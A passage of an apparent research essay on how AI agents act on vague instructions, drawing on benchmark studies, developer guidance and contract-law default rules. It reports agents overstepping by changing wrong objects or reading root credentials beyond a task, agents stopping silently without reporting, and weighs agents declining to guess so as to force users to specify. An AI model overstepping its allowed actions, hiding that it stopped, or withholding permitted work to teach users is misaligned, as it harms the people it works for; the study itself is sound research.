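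This can change what the agent should do when she doesn't reply. In the earlier example, deleting the copies was worth 4 minutes and leaving them was worth nothing, so the agent would guess. But suppose that finding the records untouched leads her to write clearer instructions, which save her one minute on each of the next ten tasks. Leaving them alone is then worth 10 minutes, so the agent should not guess.

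A literature search found no study that measures whether people write clearer instructions after an AI has questioned them or left work undone, and none that trains a model to have this effect. Zheng and colleagues gave their participants prewritten requests to send, so their experiment couldn't show a change in how people write. *Curiosity by Design* (2025), a study of a coding assistant, had people rate how easily they could rewrite a prompt using the assistant's clarifying question. Those ratings are about revising the same request, so they don't show whether a person's next request would be clearer.

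An experiment could randomly assign people to an assistant that guesses, one that asks, or one that declines to guess, and count the details missing from their later instructions. Training a model to improve users' later instructions would be harder, because the simulated user would have to learn from one task to the next. Without such an experiment, the simulation's designers would have to guess how quickly real people learn.

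## What AI agents do with incomplete instructions

Three studies from 2026 measured what agents do with incomplete instructions without special training or prompting to ask for clarification. Two also varied the harness, the software that gives a model tools, sometimes including one for asking the user questions.

### Deleting "the old one"

Ji and colleagues took 69 routine jobs on software systems, such as deleting an outdated branch of code or restarting a service. They wrote a complete instruction for each job, then made it vaguer in steps, with four levels of clarity about the action and four about its target. The description of the target ranged from its full name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several objects. The wording also placed the job either on a contained development system or on a shared one, where a mistake would spread and be irreversible. This made 32 versions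 of each job and 2,208 instructions in all. The system and the right action stayed the same throughout, so differences between versions came from the wording.

The agents worked in isolated copies of the systems, with approval prompts switched off. A program compared each system before and after the run, and recorded an overstep if the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the job required. The results, as percentages of all runs, were:

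| Model and harness | Did the right thing only | Overstepped | Asked | Refused | Stopped without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 25.7 |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 0.2 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

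All five combinations overstepped more often than they did the job properly. They overstepped in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. The test is deliberately harsh, because only two of the 32 versions were fully clear about both the action and the object. The figures measure how agents handle vague instructions, not how often ordinary instructions go wrong.

Vagueness about the object reduced correct results the most. When the instruction named the object exactly, agents took the right action and nothing more in 68% of the runs in which they acted. At the vaguest level, they did so in only 9% and changed a wrong object in 75%. Yet they acted only a little less often, in 60% of runs compared with 71%. They looked around the system, found a plausible object and went ahead. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct results from 51% to 29%.

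Agents almost never refused. When they stopped, they either asked a question or ended the session after producing an analysis, a plan or a dry run of the command. Ji and colleagues call the second outcome a silent failure, because the agent neither does the job nor asks about it. If an agent did this to the sales manager who wanted "the old customer records" deleted, her records would be safe, but she wouldn't learn that she needed to define "old".

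Greater potential damage barely changed how often the agents acted or refused. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, and refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked slightly more often when the stakes were higher, in 47% of runs rather than 42%. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing object gives an agent something definite to ask about, such as which of four branches the user means, while danger alone doesn't identify a missing fact. Haiku 4.5's questions about unclear actions fit this explanation, since it asked in 63% of runs at the third level of vagueness but only 50% at the vaguest, where it had less to base a question on.

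This is the reverse of how agents would behave if they weighed the value of information, since a question is more useful when a wrong guess would do more harm. Whether the agents asked seemed to depend on how easily they could phrase the question, not on how useful the answer would be.

### Goals, inputs and constraints

A missing object is only one kind of gap. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that developed CLEAT, compares gaps in the goal, the inputs and the constraints. It adapts 48 practical tasks and presents each in seven versions: one complete, plus an ambiguous and an incomplete version for each of the three kinds of information.

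For example, one complete instruction is to count the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal is to produce a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file but not what to produce. For a sales report, the complete instruction identifies the authoritative source, the ambiguous version mentions only "available sources", and the third version gives no guidance on sources. Constraints are rules about what the agent may open, change or do without approval.

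Five models, from the DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 families, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, making 20,160 runs in total. Huang and colleagues recorded separately whether the agent finished the work and whether it kept to the constraints, and counted a run as a success only if it did both. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate. All figures in the table are percentages.

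| What was unclear | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded | Asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Inputs ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Inputs missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
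| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

To estimate what answers would be worth, Huang and colleagues gave each run the score

(1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*,

where *C* is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *F* is the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of that task. Suppose an agent asks what to produce, gets no reply and fails, but succeeds in two of three runs with complete instructions. Its failed run then counts as two-thirds of a success. The method assumes that an answer would supply everything missing from the instruction, so it probably flatters the questions.

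Unclear goals and inputs mostly stopped agents from finishing. Agents with unclear inputs also used the most tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. They averaged about 67,000 more than with complete instructions, perhaps because they searched through possible sources instead of asking. Many agents with no goal stopped without saying why. In the Codex harness, GLM-5.3 left the work unfinished without breaking any constraint in 112 runs, and it asked for information in 55 of them.

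When the constraints were unclear instead, agents finished about as often as before but broke the rules, and they seldom asked for clarification. Answers would have raised the share of runs that kept to the constraints by only about 4.5 percentage points, to 30%, because so few agents asked. In runs where constraints were missing and the agent did ask, the estimated success rate with an answer is 65%, but those runs account for only 4% of the failures that complete instructions would have prevented.

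An agent can't get far without knowing what to produce, but it can finish a whole job without noticing that a rule is missing. The success rate was also zero partly because Huang and colleagues scored agents against rules that nobody had given them. Whether this is fair depends on the rule. In one task, once the prohibition was gone, an agent that had to create a storage bucket read an account profile and a packet of root credentials, which give complete control of an account. A careful contractor would leave those alone without being told, just as the worker in the earlier example walks around the vase. The ambiguous version of another task described secret material as related to validation, so an agent had some excuse for opening it.

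Agents that knew the constraints kept to them in almost 99% of runs, so users could prevent most violations by stating their rules. Huang and colleagues advise users to do this first. But a user who forgets to state a rule isn't asked about it and sees a finished job, so nothing reminds her to state it next time. In effect, these agents treat silence about a constraint as permission. If an agent instead treated any data the user hadn't mentioned as off limits, she would sometimes find a job unfinished and have to say what the agent may open. That would be a penalty default, covering the kind of gap that agents are least likely to ask about.

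### The same model in different harnesses

In Ji and colleagues' tests, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often ended by rehearsing the command. Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex makes asking a more obvious option, perhaps by providing a tool for it, and they recommend that every harness include such a tool.

The model asked more often in Codex than in the other harness, but it overstepped equally often in both, in about 32% of runs. In Codex it also rehearsed less and did the right thing less often, in 15.5% of runs compared with 25.3%. Some of the extra questions would have led to the right action if a user had been there to reply. Even so, the model wasn't asking when it was about to make a mistake. A harness can therefore make an agent ask more often without making it safer.

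The effect of a harness also depends on the model. In *AM-Bench*, agents in the harness NullClaw asked in 27% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in NullClaw and 3% in another harness, OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19%). Without NullClaw, the choice of model affects the ask rate more than the choice of harness does.

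This matters for any rule that relies on users knowing what an agent will do when they leave something unspecified. A manager might learn that her agent asks before deleting anything, but after her company switches to another harness, the same model might guess instead.

### When an answer arrives

An agent that asks for clarification late in a task may have to start again, even if the answer is perfect. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes with its timing. They ran four models on 84 incomplete tasks from three existing benchmarks, for more than 6,000 runs in total. A message supplied the missing information at a fixed point in each run, and the agents couldn't ask for it themselves.

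Gulati and colleagues set that point by how many steps the agent took with complete instructions. If it took 20, the message arrived at step 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18. They then counted the tasks that the agent completed at least once in three attempts. These are some of the results for short tasks with software tools and for code repair, in percent:

| Missing information | Complete from the start | Answer at 10% | Answer at 50% | Answer at 90% | No answer |
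|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 80 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, tool tasks | 57 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, code repair | 83 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, code repair | 83 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

On the tool tasks, information about the goal was almost as useful 10% of the way through as at the start, but had lost most of its value by the halfway point. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues attribute the sharper drop for goals to commitment, because every step depends on the goal and a wrong assumption about it spoils everything done so far, while only some steps depend on a particular input.

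They also conclude that an answer after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than no answer at all. Their code-repair results contradict this: an answer about the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. Even on the tool tasks, a late answer about the goal did about as well as none. Only late answers about inputs did clearly worse, and the difference was about two of 28 combinations of task and model. The samples are so small that agents sometimes did better with a delayed answer than with complete instructions from the start. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that early answers are better, but only weak evidence that late ones do harm.

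In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions at any point. Each model completed 100 sessions of simulated office work, with a simulated user who supplied the missing information on request. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of the sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

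Gulati and colleagues judge that these questions come too late to fill gaps in the goal. That judgement depends on results from the other benchmarks, because on the office tasks an answer about the goal made no reliable difference, no matter when the agent received it. The office tasks were so hard that agents completed at most 29% of them even with complete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked more questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude, though other differences between the models may explain the gap.

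Newer models have since replaced all three. The more recent models in *AM-Bench* asked in 7% to 18% of runs with incomplete instructions, depending on the model. The tasks and harnesses differed, so these figures don't show that models now ask less.

The timing results support having the sales manager's agent take a first look at the database and then immediately ask which records she means. The agent can take longer to settle a question about an input, such as which of two spreadsheets lists the valid guarantees.

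### Questions in everyday use

Benchmarks remove information on purpose, and in most of these tests nobody was available to answer the agent's questions. In everyday use, people may write clearer instructions, and they can answer questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures from 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software company. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. A session can contain many turns, so these percentages aren't comparable with the benchmarks' ask rates.

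Most of Claude's stops had little to do with unclear instructions. Anthropic lists the most common reasons:

| Reason Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

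People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Some were presumably telling it things it could have asked about. Only 5% interrupted to change their request. People with about ten sessions' experience interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one and instead step in when something goes wrong.

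These data show that a widely used agent does ask, and asks more when the work is harder, but not whether it asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the results. Claude itself also classified the reasons for stopping. The data also leave out the cases that matter most here, in which Claude guessed wrong and nobody noticed.

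### What developers ask of their models

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. His *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* covers the next major version, which told models to state their assumptions as well, and to ask when appropriate. Under that version, an agent can proceed on a stated assumption, one of the three alternatives to silent guessing described earlier.

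Mowshowitz reports that, in the revision of 29 October 2026, OpenAI wants a model to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the likely meanings where it can. It should check with the user if she might not endorse her request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. Covering every meaning works for a question with two possible answers, since the model can give both. It would be disastrous for the customer records, because the agent would delete every record that anyone might call old.

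The Model Spec has its own mandatory and default rules. Only OpenAI can set root-level rules, which users and developers can't change. A user can override a user-level principle by saying so explicitly, while context alone can override a guideline. The 2025 advice on clarifying questions was a guideline, so a model could infer from context that it shouldn't ask. In the new version, OpenAI moved the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects from root level to user level, which in contract law terms turned a mandatory rule into a default. Mowshowitz regretted the change but said it might make little practical difference.

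Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but the constitution also includes fairly specific advice about working unsupervised. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic recognizes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so it wants Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking someone a question while continuing other work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It also wants Claude to be especially cautious before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. An agent that followed this advice would ask the manager what "old" means, get on with her other tasks and delete nothing in the meantime. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

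The benchmarks can't show whether models follow the newest guidance. The OpenAI models that Ji's and Huang's teams tested predate the October revision, and Claude Haiku 4.5 predates the January constitution. OpenAI also concedes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

Advice to ask "when appropriate" is hard to test because no rate of asking would violate it. GPT-5.6 Luna asked in 7% of *AM-Bench* runs with incomplete instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 13%. Those rates look low for tasks that the models mostly failed, but one could defend them by arguing that the agent couldn't see many of the gaps.

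Caution before irreversible actions is easier to check, and OpenAI had already asked for care with them in its 2025 Model Spec. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Codex-5.1-mini in its own harness acted in 47% of runs when the possible damage was contained and 49% when it wasn't. In OpenCode, the rate fell from 60% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell by about three percentage points in both harnesses. A model that was careful about irreversible damage would have acted much less often when the damage wasn't contained.

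## What guessing, asking and declining each cost

Suppose the sales manager's agent is 90% sure that by "the old customer records" she means the leftover copies. If it deletes the wrong records, she will need 200 minutes to rebuild them from invoices and emails. Asking her would take 3 minutes of her time, including the time to get back to what she was doing, and would leave a 2% chance that the agent misreads her answer. If the agent declines to guess, she loses 10 minutes coming back to the unfinished job, opening the database and listing exactly which records should go, but there is then no risk of error.

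These numbers are only illustrative. The table gives the average cost in minutes, first for permanent deletion and then for a case where a mistake costs just 5 minutes, perhaps because the agent moves the records to an archive instead:

| | A mistake costs 200 | A mistake costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 10% of 200 = 20 | 10% of 5 = 0.5 |
| Ask | 3 + 2% of 200 = 7 | 3 + 2% of 5 = 3.1 |
| Decline to guess | 10 | 10 |

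The agent should therefore ask before deleting but guess when archiving. On average, asking wastes less time than guessing once a mistake would waste more than 37.5 minutes, and declining wastes less than guessing once it would waste more than 100. Above 350 minutes, declining also wastes less time than asking, because the small risk of misreading her answer then adds more than the 7 minutes that asking otherwise saves.

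But she may not answer. Suppose she ignores half of the agent's questions, and ignoring a question takes her no time. If the agent guesses when she doesn't answer, she loses 13.5 minutes on average. If it leaves the records alone instead, she loses 8.5, which is also less than if it had declined without asking.

The averages don't show who bears the losses. In a group of 100 managers who give this instruction, suppose 90 mean the leftover copies. If their agents guess, the 90 lose nothing and the other ten lose 200 minutes each. If their agents ask, all 100 spend 3 minutes, mostly to protect the ten. When a mistake wastes only 5 minutes, guessing loses the least time overall, but each of the ten would still rather spend 3 minutes on a question. Some of the harm from a wrong deletion also falls on customers, who may be unable to prove that their sofas are under guarantee.

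### How often a guess is right

In Arbel and Hoffman's experiments, language models guessed hidden contract terms much better than lawyers did. The results give some idea of how often an informed guess succeeds, but they varied a lot from one contract to another.

One of the contracts was between a tea company and a bottle manufacturer. In the dispute that Arbel and Hoffman wrote for it, the tea company said it expected to need 110,000 extra bottles, the manufacturer made them, and the tea company refused to take them. The hidden clause let the manufacturer charge for bottles it had made based on a forecast. Hoffman reports in *Contract MadLibs* that only 37.5% of lawyers got this right, compared with 61.6% of lay readers. Many lawyers assumed that a buyer pays only for what it has formally ordered, which is common in the trade, but these companies had agreed otherwise.

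Language models make the same kind of mistake. In the larger test of 119 contracts, they recovered 98% of the hidden terms in promissory notes, which are highly standardized, but only 61% of those in indemnification provisions, which parties tend to negotiate individually. All six models failed on the same five contracts, and in each one the hidden clause reversed a usual market or legal rule. Overall, the models were right 93.6% of the time when the clause followed the usual rule and 59.8% of the time when it didn't. A model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual, so Arbel and Hoffman treat this split as suggestive. Their figures imply that fewer than a fifth of the contracts had unusual hidden clauses, but that these contracts accounted for more than half of the errors.

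If an agent guessed this well about customer records, managers with ordinary wishes would lose an average of 13 minutes to wrong deletions, and those with unusual wishes would lose 80. Asking would take either group 7 minutes. When a mistake wastes between about 8 and 68 minutes, managers with ordinary wishes are better off if the agent guesses, and those with unusual wishes are better off if it asks. The agent usually can't tell which kind of manager it is working for.

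These accuracy rates may overstate how well an agent would guess, because the readers chose from four possible answers and an agent working out what "old" means doesn't start with a list of options. When models had to write out the missing clause for another set of 145 contracts, they succeeded 61% of the time, as graded by a model. When they had only a description of the dispute and no contract, they still succeeded 53% of the time.

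Guessing therefore fails mostly the people a penalty default is meant to make speak up, like the ten shippers with large losses. A guess already gives them some reason to speak up, since they get the wrong result if they say nothing. Whether that reason is enough depends on how much effort it takes to explain what they want and whether they realize they need to.

### Who bothers to explain

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model people who choose how much to tell an AI. Each person has a preference about some feature of the result, such as the length of an abstract. The AI knows how preferences vary across the population. Its output is a weighted average of what the person says she wants and what is typical, and it gives her words more weight the more precisely she expresses herself. She chooses how much to say so as to minimize

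expected (output − preference)² + λ × information shared,

where λ is the cost of conveying each unit of information. She can also do the task herself at a fixed cost. For the values that Castro and colleagues use in their main illustration (λ = 1 and a cost of 1.4 for working alone), the model gives these results, with distance measured in standard deviations:

| Distance from the typical preference | What she does | Effort of explaining | Mismatch | Total cost |
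|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.86 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | Explains | 0.76 | 0.36 | 1.12 |
| 5 | Works alone | – | 0 | 1.40 |

People with moderately unusual wishes end up furthest from what they wanted. Their wishes differ enough from the norm for the default to fit them badly, but not enough to make explaining worthwhile. Very unusual people get a closer match but take on the effort of explaining.

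In this model, moderately unusual people stay silent because explaining would be more trouble than the mismatch, so forcing them to explain would make them worse off. But Castro and colleagues assume that people know the AI's default and can foresee how badly it will suit them. According to *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026), people often assume instead that a fluent assistant can infer goals they haven't stated. A manager who believes this will say nothing even when a wrong guess would set her back 200 minutes. If the agent declined to guess, she would have to explain what she wants, but this would also delay the 90 managers whose meaning it would have guessed correctly.

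In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) let the AI decide how many questions to ask. Suppose an AI has to make ten yes-or-no choices for a traveller's holiday. Nine in ten travellers generally like expensive activities and the rest generally like cheap ones, but each traveller disagrees with her group on 5% of the choices. A traveller gains one point for each choice that suits her and loses one for each question she answers.

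If the AI asks nothing and plans an expensive holiday for everyone, travellers in the majority score 9.5 on average and those in the minority 0.5. If it asks about one activity and plans the rest to match the answer, both groups score about 8.1. Asking raises the minority's average by about 7.6 points but lowers the overall average from 8.6 to 8.1, so an AI designed to maximize average satisfaction would not ask.

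The best number of questions thus depends partly on how much weight the designer gives to the people who do worst. Park and colleagues tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, subtracting 0.3 of a point for each question. Four questions gave the highest average satisfaction. As they gave more weight to people with low scores, the best number rose to nine and then ten. But in their theoretical model, where the deduction for each question is larger, a very strong aversion to inequality can make it best to ask nothing, because some people will be badly served however many questions the AI asks.

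### What a question costs

The 3 minutes in the records example stand for a burden that researchers have found hard to measure. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, mostly German students, play a human resources manager answering emails. In some rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes with questions by phone or message.

People took 22.8 minutes to answer 12 emails without interruptions and about 20.5 minutes with them, not counting the time spent on the interruptions. When interrupted, they made no more errors but wrote slightly less. They also reported more frustration and time pressure, and their average stress rose from 6.9 to over 9 on a 20-point scale. Measuring only time would have made interruptions look helpful. Questions related to the emails were about as stressful as unrelated ones, so an agent can't assume that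 a question is harmless because it concerns the manager's task.

Getting back to other work can take longer than answering the question. *Souffleur* (2026), a study of voice assistants, cites research showing that people often take many minutes to resume a task after an alert, and that a warning before the interruption shortens the delay. If a question takes 15 minutes of the manager's time instead of 3, asking about the records takes 19 minutes in total, only slightly less than guessing.

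The burden of asking also depends on the question. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) penalize an agent one unit for every question, up to one more if the question is hard to read, and up to one more if it isn't worth asking, as when the agent asks a customer to confirm her only order. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and in 75% of their clear judgements they found the conversation with the higher penalty more tiring. Pointless questions seemed to cause this, and the length of the questions made little difference.

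Zhang and colleagues then limited how many questions eight models could ask simulated customers. A limit of one question per task reduced the attention required of customers by 73% but kept only 49% of the improvement from asking. A limit of three reduced attention by 36% and kept 80% of the improvement. Questions beyond the third raised the task score by 1.8 points out of 100 for each unit of attention, so a customer who would give up more than about 2 points to save one unit is better off with the three-question limit.

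The quality of a model's questions matters more than their number. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked nothing, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points. An agent like Astra can reasonably ask in cases where an agent like GPT-4.1 should guess.

### What waiting costs

An agent can ask a question without holding up the whole task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that send questions to the same person, and each can keep working or search for the answer while it waits for a reply. The model treats delay, each search, notifying the person and the time she spends answering as separate losses. If an agent finds the answer first, it can withdraw its question, so the person is notified but doesn't spend time answering.

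Searching soon stops being worthwhile. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the manager's emails define "old", and each search has an 80% chance of finding the definition if it is there. The first search has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, the definition probably isn't there, and a second search has only a 13% chance of success.

Wang and colleagues also find that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner, since it can keep working while the manager answers. But if the manager oversees three agents, a question from one delays her answers to the others, so an agent can't work out the best time to ask by considering only its own task. In simulations, a method that estimated how much pairs of tasks would delay each other cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with common rules for when to ask.

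An agent that declines to guess makes the manager wait for the result, and she may not know she is waiting. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who use AI agents daily. The participants couldn't predict whether a task would take seconds or an hour. Those who watched the agent often felt they were wasting time, and those who switched to something else lost their concentration and sometimes stayed away longer than they intended. An agent that stops without telling anyone makes this worse, because the manager may return after an hour to find that nothing has happened.

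Pu and colleagues also built a side panel that lists decisions the agent has made without instructions. In a test with 16 people, the panel helped them notice things they had never specified, though they found the work more mentally demanding. Such a panel could show the manager the gap in her instruction while still letting the agent finish her task. But for a permanent deletion, she would have to see the gap before the agent acted.

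Wrong guesses waste the agent's work as well as the user's time. Gulati and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building a report on calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal ones. In their tests, the later the correction came, the more steps the agent had taken that complete instructions would have avoided.

### When forcing pays for itself

For a single deletion, asking takes less of the manager's time than declining to guess. Over many tasks, declining can still take less time if it teaches her to write clearer instructions. Suppose every task she gives the agent is unclear and each question takes her 3 minutes to answer. Writing a clear instruction would take her one extra minute. If the agent declines to guess on her first two tasks, and each refusal takes her 10 minutes, she learns to write clear instructions from then on.

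After *n* tasks, asking has taken 3*n* minutes of her time and forcing her to specify has taken 20 + (*n* − 2). The totals are equal after nine tasks, at 27 minutes, and forcing saves her 2 minutes on every later task. But if she uses the agent only five times, forcing takes 23 minutes instead of 15.

Like Geis's results for pens, this one is sensitive to its assumptions:

| Change in assumptions | When forcing becomes cheaper than asking |
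|---|---|
| None | At the 10th task |
| Specifying takes 2 minutes instead of 1 | At the 17th task |
| She needs five refusals to learn | At the 23rd task |
| Only one task in three is unclear, but she specifies everything | Never |
| Two questions teach her as much as two refusals | Never |
| The agent remembers her first answer and can reuse it | Never |

The fourth row shows the time lost to over-specification. A manager who has twice come back to unfinished work may start spelling out details that the agent would have got right without them. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* notes that working out what to ask for takes mental effort and that much of what people want is hard to put into words, so the estimate of one minute may be too low.

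The fifth row is the most serious problem for forcing. The calculation assumes that people learn to be specific from refusals but not from questions, and there is no evidence for this. If the agent has asked "Which records do you mean?" twice, the manager may well specify the records in her next instruction, without first losing 20 minutes.

Memory can also remove the need to teach the customer anything. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that checked each question against the customer's earlier answers used 13% less of the customer's attention, with little loss in its score. Their agent remembered only the current session, so the reduction could be larger for an assistant that keeps its memory between tasks. But an earlier answer can be wrong for a new task, since "old" may mean something different for invoices than for customer records.

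The calculation counts only the manager's time and leaves out mistakes. If a mistake loses her 5 minutes, guessing loses her half a minute per task on average. That is less time than writing a clear instruction takes, so forcing never saves time, however many tasks she has. If a mistake loses her 200 minutes, whether forcing is better than asking depends on whether her instructions are as accurate as her answers would be. A question can remind her of the customers with valid guarantees, whom she might forget when writing an instruction. If her instructions lead to mistakes one percentage point more often than her answers do, she loses 2 minutes per task, which cancels what forcing saved.

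## People who hide what they want and people who do not yet know

Asking the sales manager which records she means, or leaving the records alone until she specifies, works only if she knows the answer and is willing to give it. Some people prefer a bad default to telling the other side what they want, and others do not yet know what they want.

### A shipper who would rather bear the penalty

In the example of the hundred shippers, carriers competed, so a shipper who disclosed a large potential loss paid only for the extra care and cover. Johnston's *Strategic Bargaining and the Economic Theory of Contract Default Rules* (1990) drops the assumption of competition. In his model, the carrier has some power over price and makes each shipper a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

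Suppose the carrier charges everyone 20 and the law caps its damages. Carriage on those terms is worth 45 to one shipper, so she gains 25. With extra care and full cover, it would be worth 60 to her and cost the carrier 5 more, so together they would be 10 better off. But if she tells the carrier how much she stands to lose, it can charge her 60 and leave her no gain. So she says nothing, accepts the cap and keeps her 25.

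This is an example of the strategic silence that Ayres and Gertner described. *The Status Quo Bias and Contract Default Rules* (Korobkin, 1998) summarizes their point that speaking up can increase the total gain from a deal while reducing the speaker's share.

Shippers with little at stake have no such worry. If the default is full liability, the carrier's price is high, and some of these shippers won't buy. They lose nothing by saying they would accept less cover for a lower price, and the carrier gains a customer. Johnston concludes that parties often find it easier to bargain down from a generous default than up from a restrictive one. Korobkin replies that this depends on the facts. A carrier that asks to limit its liability may look as if it expects to lose parcels, so it might not propose changing a generous default, even one that suits neither side.

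To win business, the carrier wants shippers to believe that delays are rare, but a shipper who believes this sees little reason to pay for cover above the cap. The developer of an AI assistant has a similar problem. The more it advertises that the assistant handles vague requests well, the less reason users have to make their requests precise.

Johnston also looked for signs of forced disclosure in practice. He surveyed hundreds of cases on consequential damages spanning about 120 years and found almost none in which a customer claimed to have warned the other side of an unusually large loss. In one exception, *Affiliated Foods v. Puerto Rico Marine Management*, the customer said it had explained exactly what a failed delivery would cause. The carrier allegedly replied that it couldn't guarantee delivery at a particular time or place, and the court took this as a refusal to accept the risk.

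The survey is weak evidence against penalty defaults, and Johnston calls it incomplete and informal. Courts now read *Hadley* more generously than the economic models assume, so customers have less need to disclose their potential losses. Customers who did disclose them, and got the care they wanted, would also have had less reason to sue.

### A loss that may never happen

Johnston's argument holds only if the carrier has power over price. Adler's *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* (1999) showed that shippers may hide their type even when carriers compete. A late delivery may cause no loss, for example if a mechanic gets the mill running while the shaft is away. Shippers therefore differ in how likely they are to suffer a loss as well as in how large it would be. Earlier models assumed that a late delivery always causes a loss.

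A cap limits the size of each claim but not the number of claims. A shipper who is very likely to claim is therefore expensive to serve even under the cap, and other shippers share that cost as long as she stays silent. If she asks for more cover, she reveals that she is likely to claim, and the carrier charges her for all of her claims, including the part that the cap already covered.

Return to the hundred shippers, with the same two levels of care: ordinary care costs 1 and leaves a 10% risk of delay, and extra care costs 5 and leaves a 2% risk. If a delivery is late, ninety of the shippers have a 10% chance of losing 100, and the other ten have a 90% chance of losing 130. The law caps damages at 100, and speaking is free. A carrier that can't tell the shippers apart takes ordinary care and charges 2.80, which covers the care and the average claim. A high-risk shipper then has this choice:

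| | Price | Average loss not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2.80 | 2.70 | 5.50 |
| Speak, and get extra care and full cover | 7.34 | 0 | 7.34 |

All ten shippers stay silent, although speaking up would cost them nothing. Extra care would have cut the cost of each of their shipments from 12.70 to 7.34, and the total for all 100 shippers from 307 to about 253. The carrier can't identify the ten from their claims either, because a shipper who has lost 130 can simply claim 100.

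If the ten stood to lose 200 instead of 130, the cap would hurt them enough to make all of them speak. At 160, five would speak and five would stay silent, because each one who speaks lowers the average claim among the silent shippers, which lowers the price and makes silence more attractive to the rest. Nothing in the model determines which five speak. Adler stresses this because a lawmaker who can't predict who will speak can't easily tell whether the cap is worth having.

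As a remedy, he considers paying every silent shipper the same fixed sum for a delay, equal to the average loss of a low-risk shipper, which is 10 in the example. The high-risk shippers then all speak, because their frequent losses no longer bring them extra money if they stay silent. But a shipper who has lost nothing now has a reason to invent a complaint about a delay, and one who has lost 100 gets only 10.

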